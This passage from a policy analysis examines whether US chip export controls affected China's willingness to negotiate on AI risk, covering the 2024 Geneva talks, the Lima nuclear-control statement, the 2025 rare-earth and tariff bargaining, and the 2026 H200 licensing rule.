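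Center sees more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously than in 2024, and more public mention of those risks by the leadership. He thinks that having several capable models has given Beijing "a sense of confidence". This is nearly the opposite of the pressure claim, because in his account Beijing became more willing to talk about danger as it felt stronger. He still expected little from Beijing in 2026 and advised American negotiators to manage their expectations.

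### Geneva on the five-step scale

Beijing took the first step by attending. The second requires its officials to discuss risks as well as grievances. According to the Chinese readout, both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and what they were doing about them, and the American readout is consistent with that. The American participants complain that the Chinese side dismissed the most serious kind of risk, but they do not deny that risk came up. Beijing therefore took the second step, but only barely, and not on loss of control.

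The Geneva talks did not reach the third step, a norm about how governments should use AI. Recognising that the technology "poses risks" does not set such a norm. Before the talks, American officials declined to comment on whether the two sides would pledge to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The lack of a norm is poor evidence about Beijing's willingness to negotiate, because Washington had announced that it was not seeking any concrete result.

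The two sides were further from the fourth step, a standing channel, than their statements suggested. China called the session the first meeting of an "intergovernmental dialogue", which implies a series, and the Americans affirmed the need to keep talking. But neither side set a date for another meeting or named officials responsible for holding one.

Singer writes that a deal of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, "was rejected in 2024". He doesn't say who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva. If Chinese officials did, it would be the best evidence yet for the pressure claim, since they would have been offering safety commitments to get chips. If they only asked Washington to lift the controls and offered nothing in return, that would fit all three claims.

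### Why no second round met

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued. Many people expected them to. American officials had said that the results would shape later rounds, and Geopolitechs inferred from the two readouts that a second round was likely. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue the talks, and suggested that the two countries exchange information about how they align their most advanced AI systems with human values.

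The Geneva talks took place 181 days after the Woodside summit and 175 days before the American presidential election, so at the same pace a second round would have fallen in the week after the vote. Beijing had little reason to hurry. It had failed to get the controls lifted or to secure joint research, and an incoming administration might cancel whatever Biden's officials agreed. Sullivan also thought that Xi and Wang saw AI diplomacy as a long-term process. These reasons make Chinese reluctance in 2024 plausible, but they do not show that Beijing refused a meeting. None of the published recollections of Center, Remler and Sullivan mentions a date that Washington proposed and Beijing turned down. Beijing was also still dealing with Washington on AI that November, when the two presidents reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima.

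New chip controls do not explain the lack of a second round either. BIS issued no major package between the Geneva talks and the US election, and when it published the December 2024 package, the Biden administration had seven weeks left. At most, existing controls and warnings of more made Chinese officials less keen to meet again.

From January 2025, the lack of a second round was mainly due to Washington. RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says that during the transition he told Trump's team to "pick up that dialogue", but that they took a much more "laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed in a winner-take-all race.

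Asia Society instead attributes the end of the channel after the change of government mainly to the fact that generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it. No institution with technical staff and authority over advanced models had made it part of its regular work, and Center's post at the State Department did not survive the transition. The two explanations are compatible. Continuing the talks would have required rebuilding the American side, so an administration that didn't want them could let them lapse without deciding to end them.

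The chip controls may still have contributed indirectly to the lack of a second round. They gave Beijing its grievance, which helped spoil the meeting, and after that few people in Washington were willing to push for another. Accounts of American disappointment fit this explanation, but Sullivan's conduct does not, because he knew how Geneva had gone and still advised his successors to continue the talks.

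## The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks had no second round, but Biden and Xi reached one agreement related to AI. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington had wanted this for at least a year. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, news reports before the Woodside summit of November 2023 indicated that the Americans were seeking an agreement to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order a launch. The summit produced only the plan for talks on AI.

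Some specialists thought the request was easy to accept. One told Breaking Defense (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". But GZERO Media reported in September 2024 that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal to commit. It also quoted Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, as saying that all countries "should sign up".

### Beijing declines the Seoul blueprint

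China had another opportunity on 10 September 2024, when governments at a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" (Fortune, 2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) counted 96 countries at the summit. Of these, 61 endorsed the document, including the United States, and 30 did not, including China.

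China had endorsed a REAIM document before. It was among about 60 countries that backed a "modest" call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. That summit took place in February 2023, four months after the first chip controls, so neither the forum nor the controls kept China from signing then.

Beijing gave no reason for declining the second document. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024) records Mao saying the next day that China had attended by invitation and explained its principles. She did not mention the blueprint. Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the matter. It also reported that the head of the delegation, Ma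 Shengkun of the ministry's arms control department, had asked the major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and to respect other countries' security concerns.

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the text of the blueprint, contains two passages that could have put Beijing off. One calls for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This covers much more than the order to fire and comes close to arms control, which Beijing resists. GZERO Media cited a Pentagon estimate that China had 500 warheads and might have 1,000 by 2030, compared with 3,700 in the United States. Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group told GZERO that Beijing regards American talk of arms control as an effort to lock in the Chinese arsenal at a fraction of the American one. Chinese experts suspect that American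 AI safety proposals have a similar purpose, but the suspicion about warheads would exist without any chip controls.

The other passage is a call for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. A Chinese official could easily read this as an endorsement of the chip controls, which Washington had justified by pointing to China's military use of AI. If that was why Beijing declined, the refusal would support the hardening claim. But the same paragraph includes a warning against undermining equitable access to AI outside the military, which is what China asks for, and no Chinese official is known to have objected to it. Governments with no similar dispute over chips also did not endorse the principles. The Carnegie Council (2024) described the principles as the "lowest common denominator" of agreement on military AI and noted that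 Israel had endorsed none of the international initiatives on the subject.

### What the two governments published in Lima

In Lima, 67 days after Seoul, Beijing accepted a shorter sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The two presidents did not sign a document. Each government published its own account, and the "Lima statement" consists of the sentences that match. *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), from the Chinese politics newsletter Pekingnology, sets the main Chinese readout beside the American one, which the White House (2024) also keeps in its archive. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) contains a later account by the ministry's spokesperson, with more detail on AI.

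| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Need to maintain human control over the decision to use them | The same | The same |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Consider the risks seriously and adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate, promote AI for good | Cooperate, promote AI for good | Deal with risks, make AI safer, cooperate, promote AI for good |
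| UN resolutions on AI | Each side co-sponsored the other's | The same | The same |
| Technology controls | Washington will keep advanced technology from being used against its security | "Small yard, high fences" is not what a major country should do | The same, under the heading of US "suppression" |

The spokesperson's overview shows that Beijing had not refused the sentence on military AI, although the two main readouts alone would suggest it had. The wording was largely China's own. Ma and Mao had both used "prudent and responsible" in September, and Xi had made a similar request of the major powers in his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The sentence on nuclear weapons was therefore the only part of the AI passage that went beyond what Beijing had already been telling others.

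Beijing did not draw attention to the nuclear statement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the sentence comes last in the main body of the Chinese readout, and suggested that this might reflect the reluctance that earlier reports had described. It is unclear why Beijing kept the lines on risk and safety for the second account, though it may only have been shortening a long text.

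Both governments also took credit for supporting each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution dealt with safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one with helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Washington co-sponsored the Chinese text in a year when it was refusing to license the best AI chips for China, and Beijing co-sponsored the American text while protesting against that refusal. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so neither government gave up much. But either could have withheld its support just as easily, and Beijing probably would have done so if it had seen every American safety text as containment.

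### What the sentence does not cover

The sentence on nuclear weapons is in the passage on AI but doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Neither government defined "human control" or "decision". Suppose satellites detect what may be a missile launch, an AI system classifies it as an attack and recommends a response, and a leader with ten minutes to act approves the recommendation. Both governments could call this consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even if nobody had time to question the classification. The Seoul wording on "informing" decisions would have required human involvement in the earlier steps too.

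Washington had adopted that wider rule for itself three weeks before Lima. A framework of 24 October prohibits American agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The Biden administration therefore settled for less with Beijing than it required of its own agencies.

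The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance, which would be difficult because a military can change the software in a command centre without any sign that a satellite could see. Nor did they make a specific commitment on conventional weapons. Before Woodside, the *South China Morning Post* had reported, in a headline that Lawfare quotes, that the presidents would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons "like drones" and in the control of nuclear warheads. A year later they agreed only to the nuclear part, and drones were covered only by the general promise to be prudent.

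The Lima statement is on the third step of the five-step scale, a stated norm. It is a firmer case than the 2026 Shenzhen meeting because both governments published the same sentence. It did not create a channel or a limit that others can check.

### Sullivan's briefing

The American Presidency Project's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) records what Sullivan told reporters soon after the meeting. One reporter reminded him that China had refused the Seoul document and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to Beijing's decision-making. When another pressed him, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

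He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. He described a longer-term danger in which two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He called the sentence a place to start and said that any further steps by China "will be up to them".

Reporters also asked Sullivan about Xi's remark on "small yard, high fences". He said that neither Xi's complaint nor Biden's defence of the policy was surprising. He added that the administration would support the controls until the end of its term and would urge the next administration to keep them.

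If Sullivan believed the controls had helped move Beijing, this was a good moment to say so. He was defending the controls to the press and trying to persuade Trump's team to continue them, and an example of Chinese concessions under pressure would have strengthened his case. But he may have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing Xi, who would not want to appear to have yielded, so his silence is only weak evidence against the pressure claim.

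### The chip controls between Seoul and Lima

BIS issued no major round of controls between 10 September and 16 November 2024, so chip controls alone cannot explain why Beijing declined one text in September and accepted another in November. By November, the text was narrower, Xi was agreeing to it directly with Biden instead of joining dozens of governments, and Americans had just elected Trump.

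A defender of the pressure claim could answer that Beijing was reacting to controls it expected. Sullivan had warned in January that more might come in the autumn, and the Chinese side may have offered the nuclear sentence to soften or delay them. If so, the offer failed, because BIS published its next package 16 days after Lima. The timing would also have been strange, because Biden had nine weeks left in office and a government that wanted chips in return for a promise would have done better to save the promise for his successor.

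According to the main Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that day that neither country should suppress the other from a "position of strength" or deprive it of the right to development in order to keep its own lead. He does not sound like a leader giving way to an American advantage, but this is thin evidence, because leaders say such things whether or not they feel weak.

The simplest version of the hardening claim fits this evidence less well. Xi accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security as a pretext to "constrain and contain" other countries, but at the same meeting he affirmed the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons and named AI as a field for cooperation. The spokesperson's overview lists AI among the common understandings and technology controls among the differences, and does not make either depend on the other, as the separation claim predicts.

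All of this rests on the public record. When a reporter told Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the text beforehand, he did not dispute it, but nobody has published an account of those negotiations. The readouts would look the same if a Chinese official had privately asked for chips in exchange and an American had refused.

### What a cheap promise can reveal

Leaders who already guard their control over nuclear weapons give up nothing by promising to keep it. GZERO's experts said that China had already signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, although it avoided direct official statements. Beijing could have agreed to the Lima statement whichever of the three claims is true, so its agreement is poor evidence for choosing between them.

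Some invented numbers illustrate how little the Lima statement helps in choosing between the three claims. In this example, the claims are equally likely to begin with. If the chance of Beijing affirming the sentence was 70 per cent under the pressure claim, 60 per cent under the hardening claim and 70 per cent under the separation claim, their probabilities after Lima are 35, 30 and 35 per cent, almost unchanged. If Beijing had instead promised to keep AI out of early warning and let American inspectors check, and the chances of that were 10, 1 and 3 per cent, the probabilities would be 71, 7 and 21 per cent. A promise is strong evidence of why Beijing agreed only if Beijing would normally refuse it.

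If Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing to the statement, it is odd that Washington needed a year to get it. Beijing may have hesitated because the subject was nuclear weapons. Asia Financial noted that official talks on nuclear arms had briefly resumed in November 2023 and then stalled, and a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser said that Washington had been trying for months to overcome Beijing's long resistance to such talks. Even a mild joint statement on nuclear weapons gives the Americans a basis for asking for a second one. If so, Beijing's eventual agreement is stronger evidence about Chinese nuclear diplomacy than about AI or chips.

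Beijing may also have been saving the promise until it was useful. It could have wanted chips in return, but there is no sign that it received any. It did get a cordial last meeting with Biden and a chance to show his successor that China was open to agreements. Showing this to his successor is the more likely motive, because the ministry ended its overview by saying that China was ready for dialogue and more cooperation with the incoming government.

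### After Lima

Sullivan told reporters that he had no assurances from Trump's team about the agreement. The December 2024 controls came soon afterwards, and Beijing did not publicly withdraw from the Lima sentence in response. If the controls had hardened its position, Beijing could easily have withdrawn, since the sentence had given it nothing to lose.

Neither government supported a stronger UN text. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The resolution was much wider than the Lima statement, demanding human control and oversight over the command systems themselves, including those that contain AI, according to the UN's summary of the session. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in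 *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every state with nuclear weapons opposed the resolution or abstained. China was among them, and had now twice declined a text that covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States moved further from its earlier position than China did. The Biden administration had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but under Trump, Washington voted against both the nuclear resolution and a separate one on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that the second could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That resolution, which only arranged informal exchanges among governments, passed 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

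At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document, and RSIS (2026) counted only 40 states that did. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate. That explanation does not involve chips, and it would not account for China's absence from the Seoul list.

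Nuclear diplomacy between the two presidents has not advanced much either. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump claimed a "very positive response" from Xi on what he called denuclearisation, but Wang's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). By Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that November to keep humans involved in every major military operation. That would extend the Lima idea to conventional forces, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

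## Rare earths, tariffs and chips in one negotiation, 2025

The day after BIS tightened the chip controls on 2 December 2024, Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers use them in semiconductors and weapons. It did not withdraw from the Lima statement. Over the next eleven months the two governments cut off more of each other's supplies and raised tariffs before agreeing to mutual relief in Busan, South Korea. Their negotiators met at least six times in 2025, but AI risk does not appear in the published accounts of those meetings.

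### How retaliation works

A government facing an export ban has a reason to look for something it sells that its rival cannot easily buy elsewhere. If it restricts that good, the rival's factories run short, and each side then has a restriction it can offer to lift.

China controls several chokepoints in mineral supply. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite in 2025. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in phones, weapons and electric cars, matter even more. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

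Retaliation complicates the pressure claim, which assumes that Beijing would offer commitments on AI risk in exchange for relief from the chip controls. A government that controls a chokepoint can instead offer to resume exports that it cut off itself, and it gives up little by doing so.

In the invented example used earlier, tighter controls cut Beijing's chance of catching up, so it would accept an American safety agreement if it was 50 per cent sure that Washington was sincere, instead of 67 per cent. If retaliation restores half the lost chance, Beijing needs to be 58 per cent sure. The controls still make Beijing more willing to agree, but by only half as much as they would without retaliation.

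AI risk also fits badly into this kind of bargain. Each government can suspend a rule for a year and restore it if the other cheats. But there is no obvious way to decide how many tonnes of magnets a promise to test AI models is worth, and the trade officials negotiating have little reason to raise the subject.

### From gallium to magnets

China's export ban of December 2024 is the step that US chip controls most clearly provoked. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), forbids exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer "in principle", and threatens anyone in any country who passes the restricted goods on. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese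 business magazine, called the ban China's first explicit restriction on critical minerals aimed at the United States. The ban took effect at once, whereas earlier Chinese measures had given companies a month to adjust.

China's notice of the export ban cites national security and non-proliferation and mentions neither chips nor AI. Kurtenbach (2024), in *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials*, nevertheless reported the ban as a reply to the American limits. It came one day after them, so any other explanation is hard to believe. Beijing neither requested nor cancelled talks on AI risk.

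On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries. China introduced export licensing for seven rare earth metals on 4 April, according to Mondaq. Fortune (2025) reported that exports then stopped entirely as part of Beijing's retaliation against the tariffs. Chip controls may have added to Beijing's grievance, but the timing suggests that the tariffs prompted the licensing.

Trade officials then met in May 2025 in Geneva, the city that had hosted the AI talks in May 2024. This time the two governments published one text instead of separate readouts. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) commits each side to suspend 24 percentage points of its new tariffs for 90 days, keep 10 points and remove the increases added later in April. China also agreed to suspend the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. The statement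 doesn't mention AI.

It does set up a way to continue talks, with Vice Premier He Lifeng for China and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. This would count as the fourth step on the five-step scale if the talks dealt with AI risk instead of trade. The trade officials met again in London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October.

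### Washington puts export controls on the table

After Geneva, each government accused the other of breaking the agreement. Washington restricted exports of chip design software, jet engines and ethane, a gas used to make plastic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that under the terms that followed the London meeting, China would deliver rare earths, and then "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025, *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*).

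In July Lutnick went further, telling Reuters that Washington had put renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip "in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). A week later he said that negotiators in Stockholm would discuss where to draw the line on export controls (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick*, 2025). American officials had ruled out any bargaining over the controls in May 2024, but by July 2025 Lutnick, whose department enforces them, was bargaining over them.

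Magnets were probably not the only reason for the H20 decision. Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump days earlier, and Lutnick and Bessent also argued that American chips would keep Chinese developers from relying on Huawei. Still, China seems to have gained more from its hold on minerals in three months than from its complaints about the controls in almost three years. AI was on the agenda that summer only as a market for chips. Lutnick did not link the sales to safety, and neither did the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which answered the H20 news with a stock phrase about the "weaponisation" of technology.

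### The subsidiaries rule and China's reply

On 29 September 2025, about two weeks after the Madrid talks, BIS extended its licence requirements to any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List or a similar list of military buyers. Previously, the restrictions covered only companies that BIS had named. Now a subsidiary owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another was covered without being listed itself. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the aim was to close loopholes, the same reason BIS had given for its 2023 round. The release does not present the rule as leverage for any negotiation, on AI risk or on trade.

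Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced a much wider rare earth regime. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) translates its central text, which borrows several American techniques:

- A foreign manufacturer needs Beijing's permission to export listed goods if certain Chinese rare earths make up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. A German company selling a $1,000 motor to an American customer could need a licence for one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium in the magnets.
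- The same applies to listed goods that foreign companies make from Chinese rare earths with certain Chinese technologies, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips made with American equipment.
- Beijing will in principle refuse companies on its control lists and any subsidiary in which they hold 50 per cent or more.

The first two provisions were to take effect on 1 December. Beijing would also decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of 256 layers or more, or AI "with potential military uses". Geopolitechs found these thresholds almost identical to BIS's, although the 2022 American rule set a stricter line for memory, at 128 layers. China's most powerful countermeasure therefore included AI as a use for which Beijing might withhold materials, which is how Washington had treated it since 2022. The notice does not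 propose discussing AI's dangers.

Beijing denied that it was retaliating. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, China's Ministry of Commerce described the rare earth controls as a normal refinement of Chinese law, prompted by wars and by the military uses of rare earths. It also complained that Washington had taken a string of measures in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, including a subsidiaries rule that affected thousands of Chinese companies, and contrasted the more than 3,000 items on the American control list with about 900 on China's.

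The subsidiaries rule probably affected when Beijing published the regime more than what was in it, because officials are unlikely to have written rules this detailed in ten days. Chinese experts were franker than the ministry when former officials and specialists from both countries met in Beijing in late October. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), the joint paper from that meeting, reports that Chinese participants called the year's rare earth measures reciprocal actions against American restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking tools. Their account plays down the tariffs, which had prompted the April licences.

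Washington replied on 10 October by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and export controls on all critical software. Greer complained on 12 October that nobody in Beijing was answering the phone, but Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*, citing a ministry statement, reported that working-level trade teams met on 13 October. A year of escalating controls had not stopped Beijing from talking to Washington about trade.

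### The Busan truce

Trade officials agreed on most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed them in Busan on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and China's Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations* set out what each side offered.

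| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the regime of 9 October for a year |
| Fentanyl | Cuts its fentanyl tariff by 10 points | Restricts exports of chemicals used to make the drug |
| Other tariffs | Keeps 24 points suspended for another year | Adjusts its own tariffs in return |
| Shipping | Suspends its port measures for a year | Does the same |
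| Farm goods | | Buys at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 |
| Chip companies | | Ends investigations of American firms, according to the White House |
| AI risk | Nothing | Nothing |

The Chinese ministry lists the subsidiaries rule and the October regime under one heading, which makes the exchange explicit. The two governments described the rest of the deal differently. The White House said that China would grant general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which amounted to removing every control imposed since 2023. In its own text, China promised only to suspend the October measures and "refine specific plans". In November 2025 Beijing suspended its December 2024 export ban for a year. But in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund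 said that the general licensing requirements remain in force, as does the ban on sales to the American military. China therefore kept most of what it would need to retaliate again.

AI came up briefly in Busan. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw good potential for cooperation on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He did not mention the risks of AI, though the other items on his list are all dangers that governments try to contain. The American fact sheet does not mention AI.

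On the flight home, Trump told reporters that the two leaders had discussed chips and that China would be talking to Nvidia. Greer added, "We focused on export controls of China on rare earth." In the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025), Trump mentions AI once, as something foreigners were investing in, and nobody asks him about its dangers.

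The experts meeting in Beijing that same week were discussing AI risk. They judged the official channels on digital issues "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and recommended government talks on AI safety, starting with ways to make the two countries' tests of AI models compatible. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, shielded from "bilateral pressures". So some well-connected people in China were ready to discuss AI risk while the controls were in force, but neither government had asked its negotiators to do so.

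### Which table pressure brought Beijing to

Pressure brought Beijing to talks in 2025, but they were trade talks, and Beijing's own pressure had helped bring Washington to them. The Business Times attributes the American retreat in the trade war partly to China's export controls. Chip controls alone also do not explain the talks, because tariffs too high for either side to sustain had started them.

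In 2025 Beijing offered minerals and soybean purchases, and obtained suspended tariffs and a year without the subsidiaries rule. If the pressure claim were true in its usual form, Beijing would have offered something on AI risk and asked for chips. A defender can fairly answer that Washington never asked for anything on AI risk. The White House had little interest in such talks that year and used whatever leverage it had on magnets, fentanyl and farm sales. The negotiations show that Beijing could get relief through concessions it found easier to make, but not what it would have done if Washington had accepted only concessions on AI risk.

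The same gap makes the hardening claim hard to test, since nobody made proposals on AI risk for Beijing to reject. If anything, Xi's sentence in Busan counts slightly against it. He named AI as a field for cooperation, without asking for chips in exchange, on the day the two governments suspended two of their harshest controls. This fits the separation claim best.

### After the truce

Beijing's success could have made it less willing to discuss AI risk later, because it had learned that it could win relief from export controls without conceding anything on safety and could expect to do so again. The success could also have made Beijing more willing, because a government that has just forced its rival to back down has less reason to fear that signing an agreement will look like surrender. This second possibility fits Seth Center's impression of a more confident China.

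Later events fit the second possibility better. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel at the September 2026 summit that extended the truce, Mint reported. The truce had given them a reason to keep meeting, which may have mattered more than any new confidence in Beijing. Its effect is impossible to isolate, because Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 had also alarmed both capitals by then. At the least, Beijing's rare-earth chokepoint did not lead it to refuse talks.

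The truce has become strained. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the rare earth regime to 10 January 2027, and Washington extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026). Bessent had just urged He Lifeng to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former American official told The National that some in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

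A week later BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said this broke the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, the ministry kept its minerals ban on hold for another two months. In December 2024 Beijing had answered a round of chip controls within a day. This time it waited eight days and then extended the suspension, perhaps because it had more to lose. It risked losing the AI dialogue, but also lower tariffs and another meeting with Trump, planned for Miami in December.

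## Whether selling chips buys cooperation on risk

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. This gave Beijing part of what it had wanted since 2022. The H200 is far above the performance level at which BIS had been refusing licences, though it is not Nvidia's newest AI chip.

Loosening the controls tests the three claims in reverse. Relief should make Beijing less interested in the talks if pressure was driving it to negotiate, and more interested if the controls had hardened it against them. The sales also bear on whether Washington could trade chips for safety commitments. Both questions are hard to answer because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

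### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia sold the H20 in China because the chip was below the Biden administration's limits. McGuire told Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that leaving it uncontrolled had been an oversight. The Trump administration blocked the chip in April 2025. According to Fudan University, Nvidia disclosed about $2.5 billion of H20s it could not deliver that quarter and warned of losses of up to $8 billion in the next.

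In July the administration changed its mind and let the sales resume, as part of the bargain over rare earth magnets that Lutnick described. It also wanted the US government to receive a share of the revenue, which gave Washington a financial interest in the sales but required nothing of Beijing on AI risk.

China published the Action Plan, its mildest text on AI governance, in the same month as the licensing decision. The timing appears to support the claim that chip controls hardened Beijing's position, but a government doesn't write a plan that long in a few weeks.

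The ban had a longer effect on Chinese chip purchases. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of remarks by the Huawei executive Eric Xu, reports that losing even the weaker H20 alarmed Beijing. Officials began pushing companies to use Chinese accelerators (chips built for AI work) while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell the H200. The offer in December came too late to stop that push.

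### What the January 2026 rule asks for

BIS turned Trump's announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. For the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, officials no longer start from a presumption of denial and instead judge each application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial. The main conditions are:

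- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received. If they have received 400,000, China can have 200,000.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample of each shipment there before export.
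- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users who are in China or whose parent company is, along with those from several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

Washington also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

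None of the conditions concerns AI risk. The laboratory checks the chips' speed and memory, not the models that buyers train on them, and the customer checks cover who uses the chips. A buyer could meet every condition and release a model without testing it. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026), Under Secretary Kessler gave an industrial reason for the change, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

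### Ten approved buyers and a stockpile in Hong Kong

The Chinese government was slow to let anyone accept the US offer of H200 chips. On the day BIS announced the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying China was "rejecting" the H200.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in total. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its account ten days after the summit. Greer said that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion" at the summit. Trump first said that the subject "didn't come up", then that it did, and that "something could happen on that". He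 said the Chinese had not bought the chips because they "want to develop their own".

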